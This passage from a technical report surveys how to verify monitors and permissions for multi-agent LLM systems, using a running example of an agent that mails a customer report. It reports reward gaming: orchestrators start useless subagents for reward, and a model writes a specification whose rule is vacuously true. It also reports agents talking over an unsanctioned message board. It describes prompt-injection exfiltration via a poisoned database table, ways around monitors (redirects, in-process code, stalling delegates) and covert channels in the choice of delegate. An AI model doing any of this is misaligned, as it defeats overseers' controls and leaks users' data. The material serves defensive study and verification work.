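*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies refinement to an agent framework, the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. In it, the model is a *havoc* oracle, a function without a body that returns an *action*, and the verifier must allow for every value of the action type.

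Let s be a state of the specification and t a state of the program, and write s ~ t if the two correspond. When the model chooses action a, the specification moves from s to s′ and produces event e, while the program moves from t to t′ and produces event f. The policy is a condition on single steps, Π(s, a, e, s′) for the specification and Π\*(t, a, f, t′) for the program. The program refines the specification if three conditions hold:

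- **Start.** The two starting states correspond.
- **Step.** If s ~ t, then for every step the program can take from t, the specification can take a step from s with the same action and a corresponding event, and the resulting states correspond.
- **Safety.** Whenever two steps match in this way, Π(s, a, e, s′) implies Π\*(t, a, f, t′).

The theorem is that if the program refines the specification, and every run of the specification satisfies Π at every step whatever actions the model chooses, then every run of the program satisfies Π\* at every step, with any model attached. The proof uses the start and step conditions to match any run of the program with a run of the specification that has the same actions. Every step of the specification's run satisfies Π, so by the safety condition every step of the program's run satisfies Π\*.

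A corollary extends the guarantee to the deployed system, provided that every external effect of the system corresponds to an event in the proof. This condition requires what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the checked interface.

A havoc oracle may also misstate its role, so the framework has to record which subject is acting, as the monitor does for `Is` in Ana's policy.

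Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that moves an agent from one node of a graph to the next. They wrote the specification, the program model and the proofs in Dafny, a language that has a built-in verifier and compiles to Python. The interface has only four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only allowlisted tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

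Ana's policy would need more rules than that, but most of them have a form the method can check. "Mail goes only to the address Ana named" is a condition on an action's argument, and the search rule is a condition on the action and the state. The method can't check whether the report is truthful, because that depends on what the text means. The interface also has to be narrow, because if one of the actions were "run this shell command", the proof would establish only that the agent runs shell commands.

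The trusted base contains everything else that must be right:

- the policy itself;
- the correspondences between the states and events of the two machines;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's raw output into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

Even with all of these in order, the theorem applies to a state machine written in Dafny, not to the Python that runs. The state machine does not model concurrency, timing or hardware faults. When Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events, but this doesn't prove that it always will.

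The policy is probably the weakest item on the list. The published theorem uses a function called `StartsWith` to check that a file is in the workspace. If the function only compares text, it would accept `/work/../payroll` as part of the workspace `/work`, although that path leads to a different directory. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only what the policy states.

A policy can also pass verification because the specification records none of the actions the policy is meant to restrict. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs, and ran each result through three filters before the final verification. Dafny had to accept the code as well formed, and two altered versions had to fail, one with the proof emptied out and one with a deliberate modelling error. One test agent was allowed to read only documents on an allowlist, but the specification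 template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty throughout, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was true only because no tool calls were recorded. The specification passed all three filters and the final verification, although nothing in it restricted which documents the agent read.

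When the language model could not see the code, it used the tool-call field to stand for documents, and the rule then applied to something. Ana's company could make the same mistake of writing a rule that never applies if the list of sent messages never grows in its specification. A reviewer can catch this by requiring, for each rule, a run in which it applies.

### Permissions that are used up

PocketFlow's allowlist stays the same however often the agent uses it, but many real permissions change with use, such as permission to send one message or delete one file. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a monitor that counts their use. The monitor's core is a compiled Lean program that checks every live call before the tool runs. As with the LLMbda interpreter, the proofs are about the functions that actually execute.

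Agenra searches an ordered list of permissions and deducts a use from the first one that matches and has any left. Suppose a task's first permission allows it to delete file B once, and its second allows it to delete file A once. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the task deletes A first, Agenra deducts that deletion from the first permission, and no remaining permission allows the task to delete B.

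| Calls | Before: "B", then "A" | After: "A or B", then "A" |
|---|---|---|
| delete B, delete A | both allowed | both allowed |
| delete A, delete B | both allowed | A uses up the first permission, so B is blocked |
| delete A, delete A | second call blocked | both allowed |

The change only added authority, but it blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. An administrator who tests it by deleting B and then A won't notice a problem. Comparing the policies one request at a time won't reveal one either, because the new list covers every request that the old one did.

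A better way of choosing permissions would not fully solve this. If the monitor could reassign earlier calls to different permissions, it would again allow A followed by B, but it would still allow two deletions of A. If it can't reassign them, no rule for choosing works in every case. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, the other covers deleting A or C, and each can be used once. The first call deletes A, and the monitor must count it against one of the permissions before the next call arrives. If it chooses the first permission, a later deletion of B fails, and if it chooses the second, a later deletion of C fails.

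Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check two properties separately. *Safety* means the new policy allows no forbidden effect. *Client preservation* means it still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, given the same results from outside services. For example, extending the original list with a second permission to delete A preserves every task but allows A to be deleted twice. Removing the permission for A is safe but breaks the task.

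Preservation uses a matching argument, as refinement does. Every successful charge under the old policy must have a matching successful charge under the new one, and the two sets of counters must stay related afterwards. This always holds when the change raises a limit, adds permissions at the end of the list, or swaps neighbouring permissions that can never match the same request. For other changes with finite limits, untrusted code proposes a relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that the relation contains the starting pair and that no charge leads out of it.

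The test set had 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every possible sequence of the declared calls and found that 21 revisions preserved all tasks and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved them. It certified 16 of these from the kind of change alone and the other five through a proposed relation. It certified none of the 30, and replaying a lost task confirmed the loss in each case.

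Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the 51 revisions themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the method would succeed on a company's own changes. A refused certificate is also inconclusive, because the checks are sufficient but not necessary. They tested one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its free-message limit from five to ten. Agenra certified the change, but only for messages that succeed within one time window, because the model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and the way its count resets over time.

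### A verified monitor for a task like Ana's

The largest example in *Agenra* is close to Ana's report. An agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires the text to come from a designated sanitising function and the address from a designated directory lookup. The monitor marks the permission as used before it calls the mail tool and does not restore it if the tool fails. This prevents a second copy when the first attempt timed out but the message went through. In Ana's case, P would have to ask her for permission to try again.

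Raising the number of permitted lookups from one to two lets the agent check the address again, and Agenra certifies the change. It also certifies raising the number of permitted sends, because no existing task breaks, but that change lets the agent send the report twice. A certificate that existing tasks still work therefore does not show that a change is safe.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues search for forbidden effects by running the same Lean functions on every combination of calls and supplied results up to a chosen length. With six tools and at most eight events, the search visited 12.3 million states in about two and a half minutes and found no violation. When the send limit was set to two, it found a sequence that sent a second message. With at most six events, it had visited only 66,575 states and taken under a second. Because the number of states grows so quickly with length,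 the method suits only short workflows.

In trials with live agents and no guard, fixed attacks made the open models Qwen and Hermes send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and one of 20, respectively. Agenra prevented this in every run, as did a simple check that the researchers wrote by hand for the task. Under attack, task completion fell to 5 of 20 runs for Qwen and 10 of 20 for Hermes, with or without a guard.

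The handwritten check did better in later analysis. The policy in those trials required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the sanitising function, so Agenra would have admitted five recorded calls that the handwritten check rejected. Adding the second requirement makes Agenra reject those calls too. An agent can still run someone else's text through the sanitising function and send the result, unless another rule restricts the function's input.

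Much of the system around the Lean core also stays trusted.

| Trusted part | What a fault could do in a task like Ana's |
|---|---|
| Python code that translates the policy and forwards calls | Python runs a different call from the one Lean checked |
| The declared effects of each tool | a mail tool also sends a copy to an archive that the policy never considered |
| Source labels and declared dependencies | a tool reads a confidential file without declaring it, and its result counts as public |
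| Sanitising functions and scanners | the "public" text still contains the payment history |
| The designated directory | M sends the report to a wrong address that passes every check |
| Whoever issues approvals | a careless reviewer approves the wrong message |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | the compiled program behaves differently from the proved functions |

In one test, which illustrates the second row, a batch tool declared fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the policy had not authorised. The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. The barrier that keeps the agent from altering the policy does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run its own Python in the same process might get past it.

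### Listing every channel

Both systems depend on the proof's list of effects being complete, and no proof assistant can check that it is. Someone has to inspect the deployed system and list every way one subject can pass information to another.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives a useful starting list of seven channels and measures leaks in five of them. A leak here means that a channel contained a sensitive field the task did not need. The middle column applies the list to Ana's system.

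| Channel | Example in Ana's system | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | the report M sends | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | P's tasks, W's digest, R's extract | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | notes that both P and R can read | 46.7% |
| Tool input | W's search terms | 62–86%, smaller test |
| Logs | a record of P's reasoning | higher than tool input, smaller test |
| Tool output | web pages and customer records | no rate given |
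| Stored files | a draft left in a shared folder | no rate given |

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. Five models produced 4,979 usable runs. Each run carried out the scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker.

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%. But in 41.7% of runs, the output was clean while a message or the shared memory contained data it should not have. An auditor who reads only the output would pass all of these runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs and through outputs in 3.3%, compared with 76.8% and 17.2% for GPT-4o.

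These models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between channels. The definition of a leak is also strict. If R gives P a customer's full record when P needs only the late payments, the run counts as a leak, even though no outsider sees anything and Ana's policy allows P to hold confidential data. The 68.8% therefore measures oversharing, which still matters because anything R passes to P can end up in search terms, logs or the report.

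Attacks explain little of the leakage. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack. A smaller test of four frameworks without attacks gave a rate of only 28–35%, but that difference more likely comes from the choice of scenarios than from attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues elsewhere cite the smaller test as evidence that attacks caused the high overall rate, but their own breakdown does not support this.

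Most commercial filters check only the final output. In a separate test without attacks, an output filter reduced leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prompt asking the agents to protect privacy reduced final-output leaks to 19% and internal leaks to 29%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter that also removed unneeded fields from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data the filter had removed.

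A list of seven types will be incomplete. Two subagents on one machine may share a temporary directory, a package cache or a clipboard that nobody thought of as a way to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated over an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

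### Confirming that the monitor sees each channel

Once a channel is on the list, the monitor has to see every use of it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states two conditions that a deployment must show it meets before a theorem about a monitor applies to it. First, every real effect must correspond to a correct event in the monitor's records. Second, every such event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must prevent the effect. Lean checked the paper's core theorems, but the paper does not claim that Lean checked either condition.

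What a monitor can inspect depends on where it runs. David and colleagues consider rules about web requests, such as one that permits reading pages but not submitting forms. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can identify the server a program contacts, but it cannot read the type of request if the connection is encrypted. The check therefore has to happen before encryption, for instance in the tool itself or in a proxy that handles the requests. The same applies to Ana's search rule if the monitor has to inspect W's search terms.

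Redirects are easy to miss. A permitted site may answer W's request with a redirect to another site. David and colleagues treat the request for the new page as a separate event, which the monitor can refuse. But many web libraries follow redirects automatically. If W's library does so at a level below the monitor, the monitor doesn't check the second request, whose address may contain part of the first one.

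A simple way to find such gaps is to set the monitor to refuse everything and then try each operation from each subject's process, such as opening a network connection, writing to a shared folder, or calling the mail server with the stored credential. Any attempt that succeeds has bypassed the monitor. In normal operation, the company can compare the monitor's log with the logs of the mail server and the record store. A message that appears in the mail server's log but not in the monitor's must also have bypassed the monitor. Neither check finds a channel that nobody tried and no server records, and neither covers timing.

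### Assuming that a component is compromised

Many tests check whether agents follow a planted hostile instruction. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a design much like Ana's. An orchestrator receives the user's question and can call two agents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends mail. The database has a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has the right to see it.

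The attacker has no right to see the private numbers but can get text into the public table. When an authorised colleague later asks a harmless question, the database agent reads that text with the colleague's permissions. If the attack succeeds, the agent fetches the private numbers, the orchestrator passes them on, and the mail agent sends them to the attacker. Access control works correctly throughout, because the colleague has the right to see the data.

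Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times, with ten attacks, five harmless questions and three database sizes. The table gives the average number of questions per successful leak, as a range across the database sizes.

| Model in every role | Attacker knows how the database is organised | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
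| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 for the smallest, otherwise no leak | no leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | no leak |

Low leak rates are less reassuring than they seem. Naik and colleagues calculate that one leak in 500 questions could expose the data within five days at a company with 100 employees. This assumes about one question per person per day. Even if a test found no leaks in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand.

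Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on the set-up. In a version without the mail agent, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 never did this when it ran the database alone. With an orchestrator in front of the database agent, it did so at rates from about once in 78 questions to once in 500, depending on the database. The public table was therefore also a channel out of the system, although someone could easily list it only as a source.

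Changing one model can undo the resistance of another. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator did not detect it. With the models swapped, four of the six configurations had no leaks, and the worst leaked once in 84 questions. A company that replaces W's model with a cheaper one may therefore change how P behaves.

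These rates measure how often particular models from 2025 follow particular texts. To test the monitor itself, a tester has to assume that the attack on the model has already succeeded, as Muruaga did by inserting attack calls into his runs. For Ana's system, a tester can replace one subject at a time with a script that produces any output and makes any request that subject could make.

| Replaced by a script | The monitor must still prevent | Harm that remains possible |
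|---|---|---|
| W | mail to any address but Ana's | false news in the report |
| R | mail to any address but Ana's; web requests after R's result | records of another customer in the report |
| P | the same | a false report, or every record Ana may read, sent to her chosen address |
| M | mail to any address but Ana's | an altered report, or none |

The last column matters most if the address belongs to a partner firm. The form suggested earlier for R's requests would limit what a hijacked P could send to that address.

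The tester should judge the outcome by what arrives at the mail and web servers, because effects that bypass the monitor won't appear in its log. The tests should also include the honest run, because otherwise a monitor that refuses everything would pass. In the mail version of *OMNI-LEAK*, a rule limiting the mail agent to addresses the user had named would have stopped the message to the attacker with any of the five models, however the planted text was worded.

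## Which proofs fail when delegation is learned

Many of the proofs so far rely on a list written in advance that lets P call only R, W and M. If a trained model decides whether to delegate, to which agent and with what context, some of these proofs no longer apply. Others still hold but guarantee less than they seem to.

### Code, prompts and training

In the simplest case, a programmer fixes the delegation in code. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, does this for much of its delegation. A model writes the tasks, but ordinary software gives each subagent its tools, prompt and role at every assignment, creates at most 16 subagents, and unlocks the main agent's report tool only at a set point in the program. The same process can browse the web in one assignment and review findings in the next, so an assignment can also be a role switch.

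A model can also choose delegates by following its prompt. The benchmark *MS-Eval* (2026) gives the model three subagent types to choose from (a coder, a read-only explorer and a planner), with examples of when to use each.

Finally, developers can train the choice by reinforcement learning, which scores many attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training need not change the set of agents. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three agents with separate browser tools read the same conversation and bid for the next turn. Training affects which agent acts next, but each agent keeps its own tool.

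| Delegation | Possible delegates | Basis for a call | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in code | a list in the program | conditions in the program | an edit to the program |
| Prompted model | a menu, or new subagents | the model's output | a new prompt, a new model, or any text the model reads |
| Trained model | the same | the model's output, shaped by a reward | all of these, and further training |

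Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained to delegate or only prompted to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) notes that the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code don't disclose whether the companies train their models to coordinate subagents. This uncertainty has a limited effect on proofs, because most of the failures below already occur with a prompted model.

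### What adaptive delegation is meant to achieve

The argument against fixed workflows is that they cope badly with surprises. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that a delegator keep reassessing its delegates and replace one mid-task if necessary. Triggers would include a changed goal, an outage, a delegate that exceeds its budget or stops responding, and an intermediate result that fails a check. A delegate may also be given the job of finding further delegates.

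They define delegation as dividing up work and transferring authority and responsibility, with clear boundaries and intent. Their main safeguard is *contract-first decomposition*, under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective or resource-intensive to check, the agent must keep dividing the task until each part can be checked.

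The proposal doesn't depend on any particular training method, but Tomašev and colleagues see feudal reinforcement learning as a possible template. In that approach, a manager learns which goals to set for a worker without learning to do the worker's job.

### What trained orchestrators learn

Chenchen Zhang considers Agent Swarm, from the AI company Moonshot, the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, an agent in P's position. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes an orchestrator that learns whether, when and how to split a task among subagents. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, because if they were learning too, a good final answer wouldn't show which agents deserved the credit.

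The reward for answer y to task x is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The first term rewards starting subagents, since an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. The second rewards finished subtasks. Without it, the orchestrator can earn the first reward by starting many subagents that do nothing useful, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The third term rewards the quality of the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

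The training also limits *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start subagents that need 8, 5 and 3 steps, the total is 9. Adding a fourth subagent that needs 6 steps leaves it at 9, so the orchestrator can send the payment history to one more subagent without increasing the total.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. The help page *Agent Swarm* lists 300 subagents and over 4,000 calls for later versions. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone.

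Two other systems train different parts of the decision.

| System | What the orchestrator decides | What the training rewards | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | how to split the task; each subagent's name, prompt and task | the result; early on, also subagents started and subtasks finished | up to 100 |
| *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) | each subagent's goal, context, tools and budget | the final outcome, with feedback from subagents as further guidance | a new one at each delegation |
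| *E³-Orch* (2026) | milestones, a plan, and which agents or tools carry it out | task performance, low cost, and complete, executable plans | frozen during training |

*AOrchestra* (2026) also balances performance against cost. None of these rewards has a separate term for who may read which data or where the data may go. A run that leaks the payment history but still produces a good report can therefore earn the full reward, unless the scorer counts the leak as a failure. The reward may even encourage oversharing, as Tomašev and colleagues observe that the best performance often requires full access to context.

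This seems typical of the field so far. In an overview of representative work, Chenchen Zhang lists eleven groups of training methods and marks none of them as studying safety directly.

### No complete list of chains

Ana's policy has three chains below P, which lead to R, W and M. An agent swarm, as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, has no fixed list of chains before the run starts, because the orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and context when it creates the subagent.

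Creating new kinds of agent during a run breaks the assumption behind Finkbeiner and Seidl's method, which allows any number of agents but only of existing kinds. It also breaks the argument from templates, in which P may start only R, W and M. Under Ana's Datalog policy, a new "payment analyst" matches no `Allow` rule, so the monitor refuses all its actions, which is safe but makes the subagent useless.

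Kimi K2.5's orchestrator creates a subagent by supplying a name and a system prompt, and assigns it work by supplying the name and a task, all in plain text. The system prompt is supposed to define the subagent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries", but neither call has a field for tools or permissions. Unless the surrounding software adds restrictions, a monitor cannot distinguish a "record reader" from a "fact checker". Without such restrictions, all subagents have the same type, so a proof over types is easy but shows only that they all have the same permissions.

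In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the orchestrator chooses the tools. With ten tools, a checker can cover all 1,024 possible sets, but it can't cover every role description because the number of possible texts is unlimited. Access rules can therefore still be verified if they refer to tools and data, whereas a rule such as "only fact checkers may open the archive" needs someone outside the model to decide who is a fact checker. If subagents can also appoint one another without limit, the general safety question may become undecidable, as it is for the access matrix.

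### Untrusted text as the reason for a switch

A fixed workflow runs W when the program reaches the line that calls it, whereas a learned orchestrator calls W based on its context, which may include a web page.

This breaks the assumption that the sequence of calls depends only on Ana's request. CaMeL relies on that assumption when it writes the program before reading any outside data. Finkbeiner and Seidl rely on a similar one when they let someone outside the workflow choose the path through it. The logic of delegation can still prove R's authority but, as before, it can't prove that the call serves Ana.

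An example in *Kimi K2.5* shows how directly text can control delegation. A user asked for a web page about 32 game videos. The orchestrator cited an instruction in a file called AGENTS.md to use parallel subagents for large videos, and it started 32 of them. The instruction was harmless, but anyone able to edit the file could probably have changed how the orchestrator delegated.

Adaptive delegation gives attackers more ways to influence a switch. Suppose P replaces any delegate that stops responding. A hostile site can answer W so slowly that P hands W's search to another agent, perhaps one with more tools. The site causes this switch without giving any instructions, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would not detect it.

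### Free text as context

The monitor can check Ana's one-field form for W because the field has a fixed type and a short list of permitted values, but a learned orchestrator usually writes a paragraph instead of filling in a form.

Any bound that comes from a narrow format, such as the two-bit limit for a choice among four words, then fails. A message of 500 characters from an alphabet of 64 can convey 3,000 bits, enough for a long extract from the payment history. A label still shows that the message may contain secrets, but the monitor can no longer use the format to show that it contains little secret information.

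The text also carries Ana's restrictions, if P includes them. Suppose she wants only this year's late payments, and P sends R a request for "the payment situation". R returns ten years of records, all of which Ana may read. The monitor allows this because nobody wrote the restriction as a rule.

Tomašev and colleagues explain why R is unlikely to object either. They use *zone of indifference*, a term from the study of organisations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. A current model's zone includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction, so a small misunderstanding passes unchallenged down a chain A → B → C. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. That would help, but someone would have to train and test that behaviour too.

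Information may also cross the boundary outside the returned message. According to the tool description for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, each subagent returns one message. In the video example, each subagent also had to save its analysis to a shared folder, and the orchestrator read all 32 files. A proof that labels only the returned messages would miss these files.

### Retraining

A test measures one version of a model. If a system produced no leaks in 3,000 runs, that is weak evidence about the version that replaces it next month, because we can no longer assume that the system in use behaves like the one tested.

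Delegation makes this worse because training can change how much a system delegates. In *Kimi K2.5*, the number of subagents working in parallel rose gradually during training. Suppose each handover leaks with probability 0.001, independently of the others. A task with 100 handovers then has a 9.5% chance of at least one leak, and a task with 300 has a 25.9% chance, although no single handover has become riskier. Freezing the subagents during training doesn't solve the problem either, because the company can replace them later. Moonshot has since moved Agent Swarm from K2.5 to K2.6 and then to K3.

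If the monitor runs during training, a refusal usually lowers the reward, so training favours actions the monitor allows. These may be legitimate ways to reach the goal, or they may exploit gaps in the rules. The orchestrators that started useless subagents to earn a reward suggest that agents will learn to exploit some of these gaps. They can't do this with a rule that has no gaps, such as one that allows mail only to Ana's address.

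### Information in the choice of delegate

P can leak a secret to the web without putting any of it in a message. Suppose there are eight web readers, W₁ to W₈, each assigned to a different news site, and P sends the same harmless request, "Tarn Bakery news", to whichever one it calls. Each choice of reader can convey up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so twenty choices in a row can convey up to 60.

A sequence of k choices among n delegates can convey up to k log₂ n bits. With eight delegates, five choices are enough to convey a balance below €16,384 to the nearest euro, which takes 14 bits. Twenty choices convey up to 60 bits, enough for any 18-digit number. An orchestrator that starts subagents in parallel can convey up to 8 bits per round instead of 3, because it can choose any of the 256 subsets of the eight delegates.

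These are maximums. To receive all 3 bits, the observer must see which of the eight readers P called, for instance by running all eight sites or reading a shared log. The secret must also determine the choice, with all eight outcomes equally likely. If P calls W₁ 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, one choice conveys at most about 0.56 bits on average.

The leak doesn't require an attacker or a model that is trying to hide something, because a well-trained orchestrator is supposed to choose delegates based on what it has read. If W₃ covers an insolvency register and P has learned in training that W₃ helps with customers in debt, P will call W₃ more often for those customers.

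A label on P's context covers this channel if the monitor treats the call itself as dependent on the context. After R's extract arrives, the context is marked S, and so is every later call, regardless of its text or which reader receives it. Ana's search rule and LLMbda both work this way.

If the monitor checks only the message's label, it misses the leak. "Tarn Bakery news" comes from Ana and carries no mark, so all twenty calls pass. Labels on calls can also miss a leak, because if P decides *not* to call anyone, there is no call to carry the mark, but the site's owner may notice the missing request.

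Hiding the extract in a variable keeps P's context unmarked, but only if no information about the extract reaches P in other ways. For example, R might take longer when the file is long, or return an error when the customer is in dispute. If the software reports the delay or error to P without a label, P's next choice can depend on it.

Information can also flow through the model's weights when the model is trained. The earlier argument that nothing R reads can reach W through shared weights relied on ordinary runs leaving those weights unchanged. If the company trains its orchestrator on logs of past tasks, something Ben's customer told the company in March may influence whom P calls for Ana in June. That information doesn't appear in Ana's context, so no label in her run can record the dependence. To cover this case, a proof would have to treat the training data as an input and label the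 whole model.

### Proofs that allow every choice

Some proofs remain valid after retraining because they don't depend on how the orchestrator came to make its choices. Moon and Varshney's theorem holds whatever action the model returns, Muruaga's result on narrowing scopes covers chains of any length, and the LLMbda theorem holds whatever code a model writes.

Yingqi Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds a runtime on the same idea for agents that acquire skills, write their own tools and start child processes while they run. He separates the actions a model can see and request from the authority its process holds. The first set may grow during a run, but that growth never adds authority over existing resources. An operation goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

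- the process is still live;
- it holds a capability for the operation;
- the operation lies within the ceiling set for the task;
- the policy or a person approves it;
- enough budget remains;
- it goes through a checked system function.

A child process receives no more authority than its parent. Messages between processes keep their labels, so P can't remove the mark S by passing text through a helper.

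The evidence that the software meets this design comes from tests. In the main test, all 33 tasks passed the safety checks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals out of 119. Yingqi Zhang doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from changing a model's plan or a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

These guarantees limit the harm but don't show that a permitted delegation was appropriate. Suppose Ana may read 400 customers' files. The proofs can establish that records go only to her address and that R opens only files she may read, but not whether P needed R at all or whether R should have opened one file instead of forty.

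The limit also depends on how many files the company grants. A fixed workflow for Tarn Bakery needs one file. If P may follow up any subsidiary it discovers, the company can't know in advance which files P will need, so it will be tempted to grant all 400 from the start. The theorem and its proof stay the same, but the maximum harm, counted in files, is 400 times as large.

### Learned delegation as nondeterminism

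One could object that learned delegation poses no new problem, because verification has long dealt with *nondeterministic* systems, in which several next steps are possible and the proof has to cover all of them. If every run the software permits is safe, then so is every run a trained orchestrator produces, because those runs are among the permitted ones. Retraining changes which permitted runs occur, but the proof still holds. On this view, a learned orchestrator only adds to the runs the proof has to cover.

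The argument is sound for access limits, where a single run can show a violation. It doesn't directly apply to information flow because, as with refinement, a choice between permitted steps can leak a secret, in this case P's choice between two web readers.

| Customer | Calls the software permits | Calls the trained orchestrator makes |
|---|---|---|
| pays on time | W₁ or W₂ | W₁ |
| pays late | W₁ or W₂ | W₂ |

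If we consider only which calls are possible, the middle column reveals nothing, but the right-hand column reveals which customer pays late. A proof that N is secure therefore doesn't guarantee that T is. The LLMbda theorem avoids this problem only if everything the choice depends on is labeled, including any secrets in the weights.

The other reply to the objection is that someone must define a good run, however many runs a proof covers. "R received the context it needed and no more" has no formal definition, and neither does "this subtask serves what Ana meant". SentinelAgent's intent check had to rely on a language model for the same reason. Some of what Tomašev and colleagues want from delegation, such as limits on authority and spending, can be defined exactly, but clarity of intent has no exact definition, and increasing N does not provide one.

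Contract-first decomposition is meant to reduce this gap by replacing intent with outcomes that someone can check. It should work well for code with tests, or for checking whether R returned every late payment in the file. It works less well for judging whether W's digest is fair, because dividing the digest into paragraphs leaves the same question about each paragraph. Each division also creates another handover and another choice of delegate. Checking the outcome doesn't check how the agents reached it, since an accurate report can come from a run in which P's choice of web readers revealed the customer's balance.

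## What can still be shown about a system that has learned to delegate

Ana's company can't predict which subagents a trained planner will call, but it can limit the planner's options. It can also make the planner commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider wrote, test it often enough to bound its failure rate, or train it on the monitor's decisions. These methods establish different things, so a company will probably need more than one.

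### A short menu of roles

Suppose the first planner may call only the roles P, R, W and M, each of these may call the same four, and chains stop at depth three. Then there are 4 chains of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three, for a total of 84. With n roles and depth d, the number of chains is n + n² + … + nᵈ.

| Roles | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
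| 3 | 12 | 39 | 120 | 363 |
| 4 | 20 | 84 | 340 | 1,364 |
| 8 | 72 | 584 | 4,680 | 37,448 |
| 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 168,420 | 3,368,420 |

These numbers are small for a computer, but a chain is only part of the state. If each subagent's context also has one of the four labels ∅, {U}, {S} and {U, S}, the 84 chains become 4·4 + 16·16 + 64·64 = 4,368 states. The number grows far more if every subject can run one subagent in each role at the same time. A subject one level above the bottom has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of subagents, a subject two levels above has 17⁴ = 83,521 possible trees below it, and the first planner has 83,522⁴, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹. The menu therefore needs a limit on parallel subagents as well as on depth.

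A model checker explores such a system automatically. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that the states record information such as the task, the memory and past tool calls, and that the transitions are actions. The language model can be treated as an oracle that may select any available action. AgentProof, a tool covered in the survey, turns each safety rule into a small automaton and runs it alongside the agent's workflow graph.

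For Ana's search rule, the automaton needs three states: "no records read", "records read" and "rule broken". A result from R moves it from the first state to the second, and a web request then moves it to the third. Pairing the three states with the 84 chains, plus the case where the first planner works alone, gives at most 85 × 3 = 255 combinations. If the checker can reach a combination that includes "rule broken", it prints the path there, such as "P calls R, R returns, P calls W". Once the monitor's refusal is included, the model no longer contains that path.

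The result holds for any weights, because the checker tries every choice on the menu. The menu should include even choices that a sensible planner wouldn't make, since, as Muruaga observes, the sequence of tool calls depends on a context that includes untrusted data. Information-flow rules take more computation to check because they compare two runs. The checker must follow two copies of the system at once, so 85 positions become 7,225 pairs, before counting labels.

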